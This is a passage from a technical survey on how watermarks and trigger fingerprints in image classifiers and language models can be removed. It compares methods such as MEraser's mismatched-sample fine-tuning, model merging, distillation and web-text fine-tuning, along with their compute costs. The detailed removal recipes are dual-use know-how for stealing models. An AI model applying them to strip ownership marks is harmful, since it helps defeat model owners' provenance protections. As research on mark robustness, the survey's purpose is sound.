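Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) reduced the data requirement further in *Neural Dehydration*. They reconstruct images for every class from the network's weights, identify which ones probably reflect the mark, and train the network to stop giving the owner's labels for those. Unlike laundering, this doesn't require the mark to have one fixed pattern and one target class. They report removing all ten marks they tried with less than 2% of the training data, and five of them with none. The networks kept at least 90% of their original performance.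 That is a loose standard, since a network with 94% accuracy could drop to about 85% and still meet it.

The removal cost ratio R counts repeated passes over the data, so these data shares can't be read as values of R. *REFIT* fine-tunes for up to about 20 passes, so using 20% of the data amounts to up to about four passes over the full training set. Unlabelled images typically increase each batch by half. Liu and colleagues augment their data tenfold; if that means ten altered copies of each image, one pass over 10% of the data processes as many images as one pass over the full set. Laundering needs a separate trigger search for every class, so ImageNet's thousand classes need a hundred times as many searches as CIFAR-10's ten. These methods need fewer labels, but they may save much less computation than the small percentages suggest.

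### Training a copy from the model's answers

A thief can also train a new network on the stolen network's answers. Lukas and colleagues found this to be the most effective type of attack, because a mark tied to particular weights doesn't transfer to the new network, and neither do many triggers. It is also the slowest type, with a ratio of removal cost to training cost close to 1 when the new network starts from random weights.

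Removing a watermark by training a copy from scratch takes more data as the task grows. The copy needed at least 20,000 images on CIFAR-10 and at least 500,000 on ImageNet to come within five points of the original, about 40% of the training set in each case. The copy has to learn the whole task again, and the time this takes depends little on the watermark. The ratio of removal cost to training cost is therefore unlikely to fall for this kind of attack, whatever happens with attacks that edit the weights.

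Extraction also requires the model's answers on suitable images. When Lukas and colleagues used 1.7 million pictures from Open Images, a separate collection, the attack took considerably longer than ordinary retraining and still failed. On CIFAR-10 nearly all the marks survived in the copy, and on ImageNet the copy never became accurate enough. Without suitable images, extraction can cost more than training the original model. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) puts one full attack with generated queries at about 9.5 times the original's training cost.

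Transfer learning is much faster. The attacker starts from a network that Google had trained on Open Images and published, instead of from random weights, and trains it for five passes on the stolen model's outputs. This took about 40% of the original training time on CIFAR-10 and about a quarter on ImageNet, where it ran for 23 hours and cost roughly $10.

Those percentages leave out Google's training of the starting network. But an honest developer could download the same network and train it on properly labelled images in about the same 23 hours. Compared with that training, the ratio is again close to 1. Stealing the classifier saved the thief the work of labelling the images, but hardly any computation.

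## Removing trigger-based fingerprints from language models

Removing a trigger fingerprint from a language model can take far less computation than training a new copy, which is the most reliable attack on watermarks in image classifiers. In the best-documented attack, 900 text samples were enough to erase three kinds of fingerprint, although some of the models performed noticeably worse afterward.

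### Why memorised answers are fragile

To insert a trigger fingerprint, the owner fine-tunes the model on secret pairs, each made of a prompt xᵢ and an answer yᵢ. The training minimises

−Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the answer. The fingerprint works once each secret answer is the model's likeliest reply to its prompt. Nothing else in the training data supports these answers, so the model loses one as soon as later training makes some other reply likelier.

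In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) measured how the choice of answer affects whether a fingerprint survives fine-tuning. They inserted 1,024 English prompts with one-token answers into Llama 3.1 8B, then fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions and answers. Only 8.9% of the fingerprints survived when the answers were random tokens, but 77% survived when the answers were unusual but sensible. To find sensible answers, they ranked the possible next tokens by probability, skipped the top tokens that together made up 80% of the probability, and picked one of the next three. A random answer starts out so improbable that the owner has to distort the model to make it the most likely reply, and even then it may be only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

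In both cases the training also pulled the weights back towards the original model to protect its general abilities. Without this precaution, more of the answers survived (39.8% of the random ones and 97.1% of the sensible ones), but the models did worse on general benchmarks.

### How MEraser works

For MEraser, Zhang and colleagues shuffled conversations from Guanaco, a public dataset, so that each question had the answer to a different one. They fine-tuned the fingerprinted model on 300 of these mismatched samples, then repaired it by fine-tuning it on 600 correctly matched ones. Both phases used LoRA on two of the matrices in each attention layer. The attacker doesn't need to know the secret prompts or answers.

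The idea comes from SEAM, an earlier method by Rui Zhu and colleagues that removes backdoors by retraining a network on random labels. Their analysis estimates how much fine-tuning on a set of inputs F changes the output for some other input X:

change(X) = ‖φ(X) φ(F)ᵀ [φ(F) φ(F)ᵀ + λI]⁻¹ r‖²

Here φ describes how the output for an input depends on the weights, λ is a regularisation constant, and r is the gap between the new answers and the ones the model already gives. The change is large when F resembles X or when r is large. Wrong answers make r large, so they disturb the model more than correct answers do, including on triggers the attacker has never seen. The formula relies on a linear approximation, so for a language model it motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

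Zhang and colleagues tested three fingerprints on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. The first was the version of the hedgehog fingerprint that its inventors had inserted by training all the weights. The second, UTF, uses tokens that the model rarely saw in training. The third, Chain & Hash, pairs ten ordinary-looking questions with answers chosen by a cryptographic hash. Zhang and colleagues inserted UTF and Chain & Hash with LoRA.

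In all nine combinations, the share of triggers that produced the secret answer fell from 100% to 0% after the erasing phase and stayed at 0% after the repair. The table gives the perplexity at each stage; lower is better.

| Model | Fingerprint | With fingerprint | After erasing | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Hedgehog | 4.80 | 17.33 | 7.31 |
| Llama 2 7B | UTF | 9.31 | 5.35 | 4.48 |
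| Llama 2 7B | Chain & Hash | 6.71 | 5.53 | 4.65 |
| Mistral 7B | Hedgehog | 4.09 | 15.85 | 6.87 |
| Mistral 7B | UTF | 5.01 | 8.01 | 4.12 |
| Mistral 7B | Chain & Hash | 5.11 | 5.87 | 4.00 |
| AmberChat 7B | Hedgehog | 4.26 | 25.2 | 9.10 |
| AmberChat 7B | UTF | 7.62 | 8.08 | 5.01 |
| AmberChat 7B | Chain & Hash | 9.10 | 6.07 | 4.91 |

### What the repaired models lost

All three models with the hedgehog fingerprint finished above their starting perplexity, Llama 2 by 52%, Mistral by 68% and AmberChat by 114%. This fingerprint needed more passes and higher learning rates to erase, which did more damage. With 100 mismatched samples, about 40% of its triggers still worked, and with 200, about 14% did, whereas 100 samples erased UTF completely.

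The other six models finished with lower perplexity than they started with. Zhang and colleagues suggest that inserting the fingerprints had overfitted these models and that the erasing phase partly undid this. But perplexity can also fall because a model has had more training on chat text, so low perplexity doesn't show that its abilities are intact.

Benchmark scores for Mistral are less favourable. Removing UTF lowered accuracy from 48.1% to 40.3% on the first part of ANLI, a test of logical inference with three possible answers per question. Guessing would score about 33%, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over chance. It kept 84% of its original score on this part and 89% on another, both below the 90% that Zhang and colleagues' threat model requires. Removing Chain & Hash did less harm, and the model kept at least 90% of its score on each of the five tests.

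Repairing the UTF model with 1,000 clean samples instead of 600 raised three of its four reported scores by one or two points and lowered the other by one.

### The cost of the attack

MEraser's ratio, calculated earlier as 0.8 to 3.6 in a million for a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, depends on the fingerprint. UTF and Chain & Hash took fewer passes, so they fall towards the lower end, while the hedgehog fingerprint falls towards the upper end. This range assumes samples of 512 tokens. With samples of 2,048 tokens, it would be 3 to 14 in a million.

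For a model with 7 billion parameters, the longest run takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations at 512 tokens per sample. Zhang and colleagues used four consumer graphics cards, but a single card that sustained 50 trillion operations a second would finish in under two hours.

Because the repair was incomplete, these figures somewhat understate the work a thief would need to do. Even if restoring the model properly took a hundred times as much repair as the longest repair run, the ratio of removal to training would still be only about 1 in 10,000. Nobody has shown that this much repair would be enough, but the ratio would have to grow about another hundredfold to reach 1%.

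Zhang and colleagues trained the reusable erasing adapter on the unmarked base model. It reduced most fingerprints to 0% but left UTF at 37.5% in one case. A thief who steals a private model may have no unmarked version to train the adapter on.

MEraser also worked on models of other sizes. It reduced a Chain & Hash fingerprint in OPT-125M from 100% to 0% and a UTF fingerprint in LLaMA-13B from 89% to 0%. Both models' perplexity also fell. If the published range of passes covers these two runs, the larger model needed at most 4.7 times as many tokens, despite having about a hundred times as many parameters, so the exponent b is at most about a third.

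This is weak evidence about how the cost of removal changes with model size, because the two models had different fingerprints and the larger model's was a kind that is easy to erase. The amount of training used in the experiments was enough to remove the fingerprints, but less might also have worked. LLaMA-13B is the largest model on which Zhang and colleagues tested removal, so their results don't establish the cost for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

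### Attacks without training

Merging two models takes almost no computation, but its effect on fingerprints is hard to predict. When Zhang and colleagues merged fingerprinted Llama 2 models in equal proportions with WizardMath, a maths model, the hedgehog fingerprint fell to 0%, while Chain & Hash stayed at 80%. *ForgetMark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse for fingerprinted Mistral models merged with Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. The hedgehog fingerprint stayed at 87.5% and Chain & Hash fell to 0%. The experiments used different base models and merging partners, and in the second both fingerprints had been inserted with LoRA.

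Merging is also possible less often than fine-tuning, because the thief needs another model with the same architecture, normally one derived from the same base model. Pruning was less effective, as four methods left 50% to 100% of the hedgehog triggers working in Llama 2 and raised its perplexity.

### Fingerprints that survive ordinary fine-tuning

Several newer fingerprints last much longer when people fine-tune the model for their own purposes. Yue, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *PREE*, took a hundred questions about places from CounterFact, an existing dataset, put an invented passage of background before each, and made the model answer all of them with the fictional place name "Virendale". Instead of fine-tuning, they calculated a small change Δ to a weight matrix W that minimises

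‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

K₁ and V₁ are the network's internal representations of the new prompts and answers, and K₀ and V₀ represent its existing knowledge. The first term trains the fingerprint into the model, and the second keeps the model's other answers the same.

Fine-tuning with LoRA on four ordinary datasets of 1,000 to 52,000 samples reduced the share of working fingerprints in Llama 3 8B from 92% to between 51% and 64%, depending on the dataset. Qwen2.5 7B started with 98% working and kept at least 97%. The largest dataset removed no more of Llama 3's fingerprints than the one with 6,000 samples. Even the lowest figure is strong evidence of ownership, since an unmarked model would be very unlikely to name Virendale.

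Many of Nasery and colleagues' fingerprints also survived fine-tuning, even when a model had thousands of them. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama 3.1 8B still gave the right answer to over 60% of 8,192 secret prompts.

In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to turn a written description of a fingerprint into LoRA weights. They fine-tuned the fingerprinted models for three passes on Alpaca or on medical conversations. They tested ten fingerprints for each of 15 models, and 146 of the 150 survived. The table gives the totals by model size.

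| Parameters | Fingerprints tested | Fingerprints surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 19 |
| 1 billion | 20 | 19 |
| 1.5 billion | 20 | 20 |
| 3 billion | 40 | 40 |
| 7 billion | 50 | 48 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that smaller models are slightly more vulnerable. The counts hardly support this, because two of the four lost fingerprints were in models with 7 billion parameters.

Their test for survival is also unusually sensitive. They collect 100 replies to the trigger and 100 to a prompt without it, and count the fingerprint as present if the replies to the trigger are significantly closer to the secret answer. A fingerprint can pass even if the model rarely gives the exact answer. Zhang and colleagues count only exact answers, so some of the fingerprints they report as erased might still leave a statistical trace. An owner who could detect that trace would still win the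 game that defines removal.

Other marks fade gradually under ordinary fine-tuning. *ForgetMark*, by Xu and colleagues, trains a model to stop giving a hundred answers it would otherwise give with confidence. Further fine-tuning of Mistral 7B brought the answers back, and the share of prompts showing the mark fell to 87% after 1,000 steps, 61% after 5,000 and 23% after 20,000.

### Why targeted erasure can succeed where fine-tuning fails

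Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the three fingerprinted Llama 2 models on 300 ordinary Guanaco samples. The hedgehog fingerprint stayed at 100% and UTF at 75%, while Chain & Hash fell to 0%. Fine-tuning on 300 mismatched samples from the same dataset erased all three. After fine-tuning on 6,000 ordinary conversations from another dataset, UTF fell to about 3%, but the hedgehog fingerprint was still at 100%.

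The content of the training data therefore matters more than the quantity. One pass through Alpaca uses about two and a half times as many samples as MEraser's longest run, counting repeats, yet PREE's fingerprints survived it. A capable model already gives answers close to those in an ordinary instruction dataset, so r is small and training does little to disturb what the model has memorised. Mismatched answers contradict nearly everything the model would say, so r is large.

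An attacker can also train more aggressively than an ordinary user, such as someone building a medical assistant, because the attacker can let the model start producing nonsense and repair it afterwards. MEraser's erasing phase used learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.001, compared with 0.00002 in Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning. LoRA usually needs higher rates than full fine-tuning, so the two aren't directly comparable, but *REFIT* found the same weakness to aggressive training in tests on image classifiers.

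A mark that survives fine-tuning will probably survive honest customers' changes to the model, which helps an owner track licensed copies, but it could still take little effort to remove deliberately. Zhang and colleagues didn't test MEraser on PREE, Prompt2Fingerprint or Nasery and colleagues' fingerprints, so these could be much harder to erase than the hedgehog or just as easy.

Even results for ordinary fine-tuning can conflict. Yue and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary samples reduced the hedgehog fingerprint to 0% on both Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They acknowledge that their results differ from those of the fingerprint's inventors. They inserted the fingerprint with their own implementation, while Zhang and colleagues used a model that the inventors had published. As with the conflicting results in *EverTracer*, how the fingerprint is inserted may matter as much as its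 design.

### A mark tied to the model's ordinary abilities

In *SAME*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to make a mark that an attacker can't erase without harming the model. They give every token a second, secret embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) and train the model to answer questions written with either embedding. The owner keeps the secret embeddings and checks whether a suspect model can answer questions written with them. The owner can also train the model to give a set reply to 20 secret questions about its watermark.

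The model answers secretly encoded questions with the same knowledge and skills it uses for ordinary ones, so fine-tuning that preserves those skills should also preserve the fingerprint. In tests, Qwen3-8B still gave the preset reply every time after fine-tuning on each of nine datasets.

Song and colleagues then ran MEraser on the model, with 500 mismatched samples and 1,000 clean ones. The erasing phase made the model's answers worse in both encodings, and the more it suppressed the mark, the more it damaged ordinary answers. During the repair, the mark and the ordinary answers recovered together. A trigger fingerprint, by contrast, stays erased because the repair data contain nothing that would restore it.

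The result is promising, but it comes from one model and one version of the attack. Song and colleagues don't report running their version on an ordinary trigger fingerprint, which would have shown whether it was as strong as the original attack. During the attack, they measured the general quality of the secretly encoded answers but not the set replies, which come from only 20 memorised examples and might be easier to erase.

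Another attack may expose a weakness. Song and colleagues trained the model on inputs altered to increase its error as much as possible, which made its answers worse in both encodings. When later asked how iOS and Android phones differ, the model gave a relevant but repetitive answer to the ordinary version of the question and replied to the secret version that the sum of two numbers was 10. This is only one example, but an attacker might be able to repair the ordinary answers from that point without restoring the secret ones. Song and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who knows the method could separate the two.

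SAME also takes more computation to insert than a trigger fingerprint and is harder to check. Insertion took ten passes over about 51,500 examples in both encodings, or roughly a million sample passes. That is nearly 50 times as many as MEraser's longest run. To check a suspect model, the owner must feed embeddings into it directly, which an ordinary paid interface doesn't allow. Song and colleagues inserted the mark into models as large as GPT-OSS-20B but ran their removal attacks on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

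## Removing text watermarks stored in language model weights

A text watermark affects everything the model writes, so a thief can weaken it by training the model on almost any ordinary text, such as web pages, with no special method. By contrast, a trigger fingerprint often survives such training.

### Two ways to store the watermark

One way is distillation, in which a copy of the model learns to imitate green-list output. Gloaguen and colleagues call the result KGW-D, after the first three authors of the green-list scheme. The training minimises

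Σ KL( p̃ₜ ‖ pₜ )

over all positions t in the training text. Here p̃ₜ is the original model's distribution after the code has raised the green tokens, pₜ is the copy's distribution, and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart they are. A quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step. The code adds 2 to the score of every green token, which multiplies its odds against any red token by e², or about 7.4.

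GaussMark needs no training, because the owner just adds secret Gaussian noise, ε, to one weight matrix, W. Gloaguen and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.018 and put it in a feed-forward matrix of the 31st block. To test a text x, the owner computes

Z = ε · ∇ log p(x) / (σ ‖∇ log p(x)‖)

where p(x) is the probability that the unmarked model gives the text, and the gradient ∇ log p(x) lists how much the log-probability would change with each entry of W. The product in the numerator estimates how much the noise raises the text's log-probability. The marked model writes more of the text that the noise makes likelier, so its output tends to have a high Z. Text from any other source has no connection with ε. Its Z follows a standard normal distribution and exceeds 1.64 only 5% of the time.

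Gloaguen and colleagues also tested KTH-D, which distils a different watermark and started with a detection rate of only 81%, and Unremovable, a scheme by Christ and colleagues. Unremovable adds a fixed random amount to each token's score through an extra bias layer. No prominent open model has such a layer, so a thief can spot it and disable it without any training.

### Quantization, pruning and merging

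After each change to a watermarked Llama 2 7B, Gloaguen and colleagues used the model to generate 100 passages of 200 tokens each and counted how many the detector flagged at a 5% false-positive rate. With a sample of this size, the measured detection rate can be off by up to about ten percentage points.

| Change to the model | KGW-D | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 4-bit quantization (three methods) | 98–99% | 95–97% |
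| Pruning half the weights (three methods) | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| LoRA on maths, 2,500 steps | 99% | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning on maths, 500 steps | 75% | 69% |
| Full fine-tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

Quantization and pruning methods are designed to change a model's behaviour as little as possible, and the watermark is part of that behaviour. Pruning half the weights of the GaussMark model raised the perplexity of its text from 7.5 to between 10.5 and 10.8, but the detector still flagged at least 91% of that text. A thief can't push either method much further, because text quality dropped too much when the weights were quantized below 4 bits or when more than 50% of them were pruned.

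Merging removes the watermark more effectively, but this test merged the marked model with the unmarked original, and a thief who had the original would not need to remove the watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues chose this as a harder test than ordinary merging, where the other models usually descend from the same marked model.

### Fine-tuning on web text

Each step of the web-text runs processed 32 sequences of 512 tokens, so R was 8.2 million tokens for 500 steps and 41 million for 2,500. Dividing by the 2 trillion training tokens gives removal cost ratios of 4.1 and 20 in a million. The shorter run takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly as many as MEraser's longest run.

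Training on ordinary web text both erases the watermark and keeps the model fluent, so the thief doesn't need a separate repair phase. After 500 steps, the perplexity of the KGW-D model's text had fallen from 6.6 to 5.7, while that of the GaussMark model's text had risen slightly, from 7.5 to 7.7.

These runs may overstate the cost of removal because the learning rate was low, rising gradually to a peak of 0.00001 over the first 500 steps. A higher rate weakened watermarks further in *REFIT*'s tests on image classifiers, and it might do the same here without extra tokens.

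LoRA removed less; on web text, it left KGW-D at 76% after 500 steps and 52% after 2,500. But Gloaguen and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, and GaussMark adds its noise to a feed-forward matrix, which this training did not change. The test is therefore weak evidence of what LoRA can do when the attacker trains every layer.

The maths runs weakened the marks less than the web-text runs did, even though they used sequences of up to 2,048 tokens and so processed up to four times as many tokens per step. The table's figures come from passages that continue news articles, and training on maths has little effect on how a model writes news. When Gloaguen and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models' answers to maths questions, none of the marks survived. Someone who turns a stolen model into a maths tutor therefore removes the watermark from most of the tutor's output.

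They also tried to make KGW-D last longer. They removed it by fine-tuning, noted which weights had moved most, and inserted it again in only the remaining weights. Full fine-tuning on web text still reduced detection to 34% and then 22%, practically the same as before. Fine-tuning seems able to remove the watermark regardless of which weights hold it.

### Weakened or removed

A detection rate of 22% makes the watermark nearly useless for deciding who wrote a single passage. Identifying a model is easier, because its owner can collect any number of passages from the suspect model. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026) use this in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, pooling evidence from many replies. If 22 out of 100 passages exceed a threshold that five would be expected to exceed by chance, the probability of a coincidence is below one in 100 million, assuming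 the passages are independent.

By the standard of the removal game, KGW-D was still present after 41 million tokens of training, and it is unknown how much more training would remove it. Training on five times as many tokens narrowed the gap between its detection rate and the false-positive rate only from 30 points to 17, though the falling learning rate in the longer run may explain part of the slowdown. KTH-D was much weaker. Its detection rate was 9% after 500 steps, too low to distinguish reliably from chance with 100 passages.

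Owners can't simply make the watermark stronger, because that damages the model's writing. Hwang and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that distilled a green-list watermark into Llama 3.1 8B for French text only, with a score bonus of 4 instead of 2. Perplexity on French stories rose from 4.63 to 28.27, and the stories' average grade from a language model fell from 7.76 to 3.73. The earlier evaluation missed most of this damage because it relied largely on multiple-choice questions and reported a different quantity as perplexity. A bonus of 2 still more than doubled the perplexity, and a bonus of 1 made the watermark too weak to detect reliably after changes to the model.

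### OpenStamp

Two schemes from August 2026 survive fine-tuning better. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, put the watermark in the model's last layer, a matrix U that turns the internal state h into a score for every token. They replace U with

U + GSP

P maps h to a representation in which passages with similar meanings lie close together. S uses that representation to choose from 254 green lists, usually blending several, and G raises the scores of the tokens on the chosen lists. The detector measures how much likelier a text is under the marked model than under the original by averaging log(p_marked / p_original) over the text's tokens. It flagged at least 99% of the marked text at a false-positive rate of 1%.

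This detector also improves detection of older watermarks. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it raised detection of GaussMark in Llama 2 7B from 74% to 92%, and of KGW-D from 97% to 100%. Those models had no fine-tuning, but the gain suggests that a better detector would still find some marks that look erased under their original detectors.

Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned the watermarked models on web text, using LoRA on the internal layers and the output layer. The run took 2,500 steps and used about 60 million tokens, or 0.003% of the tokens in a 2-trillion-token training run. In both Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, all four watermarks they compared weakened, and OpenStamp kept the most strength.

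One pass of training on Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, produced the same split between domains as the maths experiment. The table gives detection rates for Llama 2 7B at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Mark | News continuations | Replies to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| KGW-D | 95% | 9% |
| GaussMark | 78% | 30% |
| Unremovable | 97% | 71% |
| OpenStamp | 100% | 70% |

The fine-tuning pass uses at most 27 million tokens. Many users do similar fine-tuning to turn a base model into an assistant, so they can accidentally remove most of the KGW-D watermark from the assistant's replies.

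A thief could also throw away the marked output layer and train a new one. Bakshi and colleagues tried this with the rest of the network frozen. The marked model had a perplexity of 15.1. With a new output layer, perplexity was 78,529 after 80 million training tokens and still 352 after 800 million. The stolen layer differs from the unmarked one only by a small offset, but this attack starts from random numbers, so it is a poor guide to the least compute needed to attack that layer.

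OpenStamp depends on the owner keeping the original U private. Anyone who has it can put it back, so the method doesn't suit models whose unmarked weights are already public.

### A watermark in a few secret experts

Mixture-of-experts models divide each layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) presents WoE, a watermark for such models that uses just three experts, one in each of three late layers. The owner picks the experts with a secret seed and trains each one to raise the probability of green tokens whenever the router selects it.

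To test a text, the owner runs it through the marked model and notes the positions where a secret expert was active. The owner then counts the green tokens that follow those positions, H, and computes

Z = (H − Σ μₜ) / √( Σ μₜ(1 − μₜ) )

where μₜ is the total probability that the unmarked model gives to green tokens at position t. Subtracting μₜ keeps predictable green words from counting as evidence. Across eight models, the largest with 141 billion parameters, the detector flagged an average of 92.5% of marked 300-token texts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

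te Lintelo and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on web text for 1,000 steps, using LoRA on nearly every layer. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 16 billion.

| Mark | OLMoE before | OLMoE after | DeepSeek before | DeepSeek after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoE | 95.3% | 60.4% | 91.6% | 65.5% |
| GaussMark | 88.1% | 38.5% | 86.3% | 37.2% |
| KGW-D | 90.1% | 17.2% | 85.8% | 18.6% |

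With eight sequences of up to 512 tokens per step, the run processed at most 4.1 million tokens, about two millionths of a 2-trillion-token training run. Gloaguen and colleagues used twice as many tokens in their shorter run, but their LoRA runs weakened KGW-D far less. The learning rate here was 20 times higher and the adapters covered more of the network, which is consistent with the suspicion that the earlier attack was too weak. The stricter false-positive rate also lowers the figures, and te Lintelo and colleagues had inserted KGW-D with LoRA, which may have made it easier to remove.

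Similar fine-tuning of the unmarked models lowered their average score on five benchmarks by 1.1 to 1.3 points, so this kind of attack does little harm to a model's performance. WoE's detection rate fell mostly in the first 500 steps and then levelled off. Longer training at the same rate might remove little more of the watermark, but more aggressive training might remove more.

A thief who knows the watermarking method can attack the secret experts directly, without training. These experts are among 104 candidates in OLMoE and 169 in DeepSeek. Switching off all the candidates removed the watermark, but it also lowered benchmark accuracy by 5 to 6 points and more than doubled perplexity. Fine-tuning might repair some of that damage. Switching off half of them lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and left detection at 62% and 55% in the two models. Te Lintelo and colleagues also tried three measurements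 of the weights but could not identify the secret experts with any of them. A thief who had the unmarked weights could find the experts by comparing them with the watermarked weights. Quantization to 4 bits lowered detection by only about five points.

Training a copy on the watermarked model's output didn't remove the watermark either. Te Lintelo and colleagues had each watermarked model write 40,000 passages, then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a dense model, on them. They still detected the watermark in about 80% of the new model's texts. Training a copy was the most reliable attack on image classifiers, but the copy of a text model learns from output that contains the watermark.

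### Marks passed on through training feedback

*Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark in how a model solves problems rather than in its word choice. A developer can train a model, the student, on scores from a second model, the evaluator. The student writes 16 answers to each problem, the evaluator scores them from 0 to 100, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The evaluator's owner can build secret preferences into the scores, for example by adding five points to a good answer that solves a programming problem top-down and subtracting five from one that works bottom-up. The student acquires these preferences without seeing any text from the evaluator.

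Li and colleagues measure the watermark by how much more often, in percentage points, the student uses the preferred methods than a matched student trained on ordinary scores. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, this difference fell only from 15.35 to 15.17 points after 1,024 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on conversations. Preferences about wording faded more. On one test set, Llama 3 8B's preference for closing maths solutions with "Therefore" instead of "So" fell from 64.9 to 58.4 points.

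Training aimed at the mark removed much more of it. Fine-tuning on prompts that covered all the preferences equally brought the Qwen mark down to 7.2 points after 2,048 steps. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the opposite preferences brought it down to 1.8. Ordinary fine-tuning had removed almost nothing in half as many steps, so the longer runs alone can't explain the difference. To use the reinforcement learning attack, a real attacker would first have to work out which preferences the owner chose.

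Removing the mark took at least ten times as many steps as the marked training run, which took at most 200. If the steps were the same size, the developer would have needed less computation to repeat that run with a different evaluator. If each removal step used 800 answers of up to 2,048 tokens, as in the marked run, removal would take at most about 0.2% of the computation needed to pretrain a model of that size on 2 trillion tokens.

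### Which cheap operations work

The table compares the number of tokens each attack uses with its effect. Ratios are in parts per million of the 2 trillion training tokens. LoRA uses less compute per token, so measuring compute instead of tokens would reduce its ratios by about a third.

| Operation | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 4 bits, or pruning half the weights | close to 0 | KGW-D and GaussMark still detectable in over 90% of texts |
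| Disabling Unremovable's extra layer | 0 | Mark gone |
| LoRA on maths, attention layers only, 2,500 steps | up to 82 | KGW-D and GaussMark nearly intact in general text |
| LoRA on web text, nearly all layers, 1,000 steps | up to 2 | KGW-D at 17–19%, GaussMark at 37–39%, WoE at 60–66% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 20 | KGW-D at 22%, GaussMark at 29% |
| Training a new output layer | 400 | OpenStamp gone, model unusable |

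The attack that used the most tokens was the least useful, while one of the runs that used the least compute did the most damage to KGW-D. The choice of text and the learning rate seem to matter more than the amount of training. A thief who wants single passages to escape detection can fine-tune on broad web text at a fairly high learning rate, which takes little compute and is effective against KGW-D and GaussMark. OpenStamp and WoE remain detectable for longer, but the evidence comes from their inventors, who have less reason than a thief to look for the best attack. None of these fine-tuning runs has clearly removed KGW-D, GaussMark or WoE when the owner can pool hundreds of passages.

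## Whether larger models need more training to forget a mark

If owners increase their training data in proportion to model size, the removal cost ratio falls with size as long as b, the exponent in R ∝ N^b, is below 1. To measure b directly, a researcher would put the same kind of mark into models of several sizes, attack them all the same way, and record how many tokens each model processed before its mark fell below the detection threshold. None of the removal studies described so far did this. Most used models with about 7 billion parameters, and those that compared sizes usually gave every model the same amount of training and counted the remaining marks.

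An estimate of b therefore has to combine these partial comparisons with research on how language models forget in general.

### Comparisons across model sizes

Nasery and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether larger models need more training to forget a mark. They put fingerprints of the same design into Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each model on Alpaca. With 8,192 fingerprints per model, roughly half survived at every size. With 1,024, more survived in the smaller models than in the larger ones.

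Erasing half of the fingerprints took about the same number of tokens in each model, which implies that b is about 0. If b were 1, the largest model would have needed eight times as many tokens as the smallest to lose the same share, so it should have kept more of its fingerprints after the same training. That difference would probably have been visible, since a fivefold increase in training clearly weakened the mark in the ForgetMark experiment.

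The first of the comparison's two weaknesses is that 8,192 fingerprints take up more of a small model's capacity than of a large one's. This crowding would make the small model lose more of them, so correcting for it would push b below 0, which fits the result with 1,024 fingerprints.

The other weakness is that each model's secret answers came from its own predictions, so the fingerprints differed between models. When Nasery and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on answers from the smaller models, fewer fingerprints survived fine-tuning. The 8-billion-parameter model had originally assigned a typical probability of 0.6% to its own answers, 0.4% to those from the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.2% to those from the smallest. A fair test of size would need answers that are equally probable under every model.

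Other comparisons also suggest a low b, but they are weaker. Te Lintelo and colleagues' fine-tuning left KGW-D and GaussMark about as detectable in OLMoE as in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but one model is only 2.3 times the size of the other, so even a b of 1 might not have produced a large gap. MEraser's upper limit of about a third for b comes from two models with different fingerprints. In Chen and colleagues' tests, nearly every fingerprint survived three passes of fine-tuning at every model size, so removal must take more than that, but the results don't show how much more.

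### Larger models lose general knowledge more slowly

Results on general forgetting are very different. *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) reported that larger pretrained models forgot less of one task when they later learned another.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, found a formula for a similar effect in language models. They fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on twelve kinds of text, then measured how much worse each model had become at predicting general web text like that used in its original training. The results of 1,500 runs fit

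L = L₀ + A · F^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

L₀ and L are the losses on general web text before and after fine-tuning. F is the number of distinct tokens in the fine-tuning data, and p is the share of general web text mixed into the training. The other letters are constants with a separate value for each kind of text. A larger F increases forgetting because the model can train longer before it overfits, and so moves further from its starting point.

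With 30 million tokens of GitHub code and no web text mixed in, the formula gives a rise in loss of about 0.62 for the smallest model and 0.12 for the largest. Bethune and colleagues suggest that a small model has to learn the new task with capacity it was using for what it learned before, while a large one has room for both.

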